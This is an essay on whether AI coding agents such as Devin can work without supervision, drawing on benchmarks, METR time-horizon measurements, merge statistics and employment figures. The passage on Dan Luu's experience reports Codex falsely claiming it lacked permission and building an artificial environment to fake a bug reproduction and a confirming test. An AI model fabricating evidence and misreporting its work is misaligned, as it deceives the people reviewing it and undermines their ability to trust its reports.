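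None of this showed in the spring of 2024 how fast agents would improve. Two scores above 12% within a few weeks were weak evidence for a forecast. Mowshowitz gave the better reason to expect progress, which was that the same loop would work better with each stronger model. Even tuliren, after eight failures out of ten, expected that Devin could be a lot better within six months.

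## Can coding agents now work without supervision?

Devin did improve. About 34% of its pull requests were merged into the main code in 2024 and about 67% in 2025, according to a summary of Cognition's figures by the GitHub user pablordoricaw. Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* rated it "senior-level at codebase understanding but junior at execution". The merge rate could have doubled because the agent got better or because its users learned which jobs to give it. It also doesn't show how hard the jobs were, or how much work people did before and after the agent's part.

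### Complex software

SWE-bench was a poor test of Valdarrama's claim that agents do worse as software gets more complex, because most of its problems were small. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* is a better test. It has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects, the largest with 3.8 million lines of code. Most tasks come from pull requests by engineers who had made at least 100 commits (saved changes) to that project.

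The instructions resemble a hurried message from a colleague. In one sample, a service that copies changes out of a Postgres database has stopped reporting its progress to the database. A backlog grows for hours until someone restarts the service, though everything else seems to work. The agent has to find the cause and fix it, given the clue that the problem always starts after a certain kind of large transaction. The message is 549 characters long and names almost no code, while a comparable sample from SWE-Bench Pro is 5,888 characters long and lists the functions to write.

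Snorkel AI reports two figures for each model. The Basic Solve Rate is the share of runs in which the code works, meaning that it passes tests written in advance and, for new features, further tests that another model adapts to the particular solution. The Tasteful Solve Rate counts only the runs that also pass four quality checks, which cover a list of criteria for the task, unnecessary bulk, the project's existing practices, and how the code compares with an expert's solution.

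Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a Basic Solve Rate of 61.8% and the highest Tasteful Solve Rate, at 39.3%. Out of 100 attempts, about 62 produce working code, but only 39 of those also fit the project. A company that merged all the working code would merge about 23 changes that fail the quality checks, more than a third of the changes it merged.

Two language models judge the taste by comparing each solution with the expert's, so an agent with a sensible but different design could lose marks. Snorkel AI set the passing score low and checked it against human reviewers. The gap is also plausible given METR's finding that maintainers would reject about half of the fixes that passed SWE-bench's tests.

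Code quality is improving faster than the chance that the code works. The earlier Opus 4.7 had a Basic Solve Rate of 46.8% and a Tasteful Solve Rate of 18.1%. Opus 5.5's Basic Solve Rate was about a third higher, and its Tasteful Solve Rate was more than twice as high. This counts against the view that AI-written code will always be messy.

Each Senior SWE-Bench task, however, is a single change to code that experienced people have kept in order. Valdarrama complained about going in circles after many changes to code that nobody has read. An agent could do well on the benchmark and still run into that problem.

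METR, the nonprofit behind the maintainer study, measures complexity by how long a task takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describes its main measure, the 50% time horizon, as the human completion time of software tasks that a model solves with 50% probability. METR's standard method models the chance of success on a task that takes people *t* hours as

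1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If time stands in for complexity, Valdarrama's claim is that β is positive, which hardly anyone would dispute. The practical question is how fast *h* is growing.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. The best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026). At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, so a year earlier it would have been about half a working day.

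The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be as short as 17 hours or as long as 92. Fithian also found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for models, so some of the early growth in the horizon was easier to achieve than it looked. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises with length, which makes the recent growth more meaningful.

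A person who finished only half of their week-long projects would need a supervisor who could tell which half. A program can do that for many of METR's tasks, because success is easy to check. Easy checking also helps models get good at these tasks, because developers can train a model by rewarding it whenever the check passes. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, a task with no such check, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

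### Who checks the work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test of AI models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather the context and use the tools themselves, and people grade the results by the standard they apply to an employee. In October 2026 the two leading models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

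The next month, Hong (2026) reported results for six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models met the employee standard, not even the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

Much of this work isn't programming, so the scores are a poor measure of how often an agent's code will fail. But they suggest that a model can lead the benchmarks and still need someone to check its work.

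A reviewer can go wrong by trusting the agent's evidence. In *Agentic coding notes from Galapogos Island*, the programmer Dan Luu describes asking OpenAI's Codex in 2025 to find which change within a range of dates had introduced a user interface bug. Codex first named a change outside that range, then one or two others that were obviously wrong, then a plausible one. When Luu asked for proof, Codex reported that it had written a test confirming the answer.

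Luu asked for a video of the bug in the normal test environment. Codex falsely replied that it lacked permission and offered a video from a different browser setup. That video convincingly showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. But Luu was suspicious, so he tried both versions by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial environment to fake a reproduction of the bug.

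Someone reviewing that work in the usual way might have approved it, because a failing test and a video are what a careful reviewer asks for. One incident with a 2025 model can't show how often this happens, but it does show that human approval is a weak guarantee when the reviewer has looked only at evidence the agent selected.

Luu responded by using agents much more. He thinks heavy testing can beat human review, an argument he bases on ten years at Centaur, a processor design company. Centaur didn't review code by default and had almost no hand-written tests. Instead, about 1,000 machines generated and ran new tests around the clock for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers. According to Luu, the company shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

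In this kind of testing, a program generates huge numbers of inputs and checks that the results obey specified rules. It can catch some of the defects that Valdarrama feared a quick reading would miss. For example, a race condition that causes a failure once in a thousand runs will almost certainly not show up in a single run, but the chance of seeing it at least once in 5,000 independent runs is more than 99%. Agents also make such tests easier to write. A skeptic who tried the method with Claude after reading Luu's advice found several classes of bugs worth fixing.

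Luu is probably right that many companies overrate review. Their reviewers already let through far more bugs than Centaur shipped, and agents can write more code than any team can read. But random testing needs a rule for what counts as a correct result. A processor has an exact specification, but an app's rules may never have been written down. Testing also won't catch duplicated logic as long as every copy works. Half of the Centaur engineers on this work were testers, so the company had moved human effort from reading code to deciding how to test it.

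Many Devin users seem to do little review or testing. Amplifying's *Devin* counts 83,590 pull requests that Devin opened on public GitHub in eight weeks of late summer and fall 2026. People merged 70.4% of them. Of the merged pull requests, 86.9% had no recorded review, and in a sample of them, fewer than half changed a test file. In a smaller sample, the median time from opening to merging was 23 minutes.

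Some of these people may have read the code without leaving a record, and many of the projects must be hobbies where a bug does no harm. In projects that belong to a company or have at least ten stars (GitHub's version of a bookmark), a human reviewed 51.6% of the merged changes. So agents already do a lot of work with little visible supervision, though a merge doesn't prove that the code was correct. Cognition calls code review "the new bottleneck" and sells a tool to speed it up. Valdarrama reported much the same problem when he lost track of his own agents.

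### Devin at work

Devin is now widely used. Citigroup's chief executive, Jane Fraser, said in October 2026 that 14,000 of the bank's engineers use it, as Shao reports. Cognition's annualized revenue passed $1 billion in September, though that figure includes revenue from Windsurf, a code editor the company bought. The cheapest paid plan costs $20 a month, down from $500 at the general release.

According to Cognition's *More Devins in More Places* (2026), Mercedes-Benz cut an eight-month modernization of old software to eight days, and the Brazilian bank Itaú fixes 70% of security vulnerabilities automatically. These are success stories from Devin's seller, which doesn't say how much of the work the customers' own engineers did. Cognition tried to measure the hours Devin saves more carefully in *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer*, asking 126 users how long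 258 sessions of work would have taken without Devin. This is better evidence than an anecdote, but it still relies on users' guesses about work they didn't do.

Cognition's figures for its own code are more impressive. In May 2026, Devin committed 89% of the code from the company's engineers, and agents in Windsurf committed the rest. Two years earlier, Wu's examples of Devin's work had been things like the search bar.

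There is a strong case that events have overtaken the skeptics. Agents commit all the code at a company that investors value at $48 billion. Their horizon is about a work week, and another year of the same growth would make it about ten weeks. They may even be speeding up the development of their successors. Newsroom America reports that a heavily redacted METR study suggested AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Developers who concluded from Devin's failures in 2024 that agents would never do professional work were wrong.

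But Cognition still employs engineers to direct those agents. Even the new Devin Bots contact people when they get stuck or need a decision, and customers choose which changes a Bot may make without approval. "It's always up to the human where we're driving to," Wu told Shao in November 2026.

Wu has been fairly consistent about this. Every's *How Cognition Built the World's First Coding Agent Before Claude Code* presents him as thinking engineers may never write code again, but he has never treated writing code as the whole job. Even in his June 2024 talk, he said Devin doesn't decide what to build. The company's marketing is less clear. On its website, Cognition promises to expand human capacity, "not by replacing meaningful work", while advertising an autonomous software engineer that ships production code on its own. The word "meaningful" is ambiguous, since the repetitive work Cognition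 wants agents to handle is some people's whole job.

### Fewer engineers, or none

In the same 2024 talk, Wu estimated that engineers spend 10–20% of their time working out a solution and 80–90% implementing it. If agents did all the implementation, each engineer could finish five to ten times as many projects, the same gain Wu predicted. But if design takes 20% of the original time and checking the agents' work takes another 20%, the gain falls to 2.5 times, so whether someone has to read the code affects how many engineers a company needs.

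The number of jobs also depends on demand. If each engineer produces *P* times as much and people want *D* times as much software, the number of engineers changes by a factor of *D*/*P*. Wu thought demand was well over ten times current output. If productivity rose five to ten times, that would mean at least as many engineers and perhaps twice as many. But if productivity rose fivefold and demand only threefold, there would be 40% fewer. Wu, who sells a product meant to raise *P*, gave no measurements for either number.

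Forkast reports that engineering headcount at major technology firms was 11% lower in 2025 than in 2019, while engineers' share of employees at those firms rose from 46% to 55%. If agents had been the main cause of the decline, that share should have fallen. Agents also weren't much use for most of that period. The figures stop before 2026, when the models improved most, so they can't rule out that agents have a larger effect on employment now.

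A single company's headcount could mislead in either direction. Fraser said that Citigroup had brought work in-house and cut its spending on technology vendors by 30% in a year because of Devin's efficiency. The bank could keep all its engineers while its vendors needed fewer.

Fewer jobs would be bad for engineers, but it wouldn't mean that agents had fully replaced them. A company that hires six people where it once hired ten still relies on those six to decide what the software should do and to take responsibility when it fails. To replace those six as well, it would need agents it could trust with those decisions, and Epoch's and METR's results on judgment suggest it doesn't have such agents yet.

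Training could connect the two. Someone in Wu's audience asked how junior engineers would learn once agents did the simple tasks that juniors usually learn from. Wu expected them to practice fundamentals earlier, such as understanding a problem and recognizing its edge cases, but he didn't explain how they would do that without the simple tasks.
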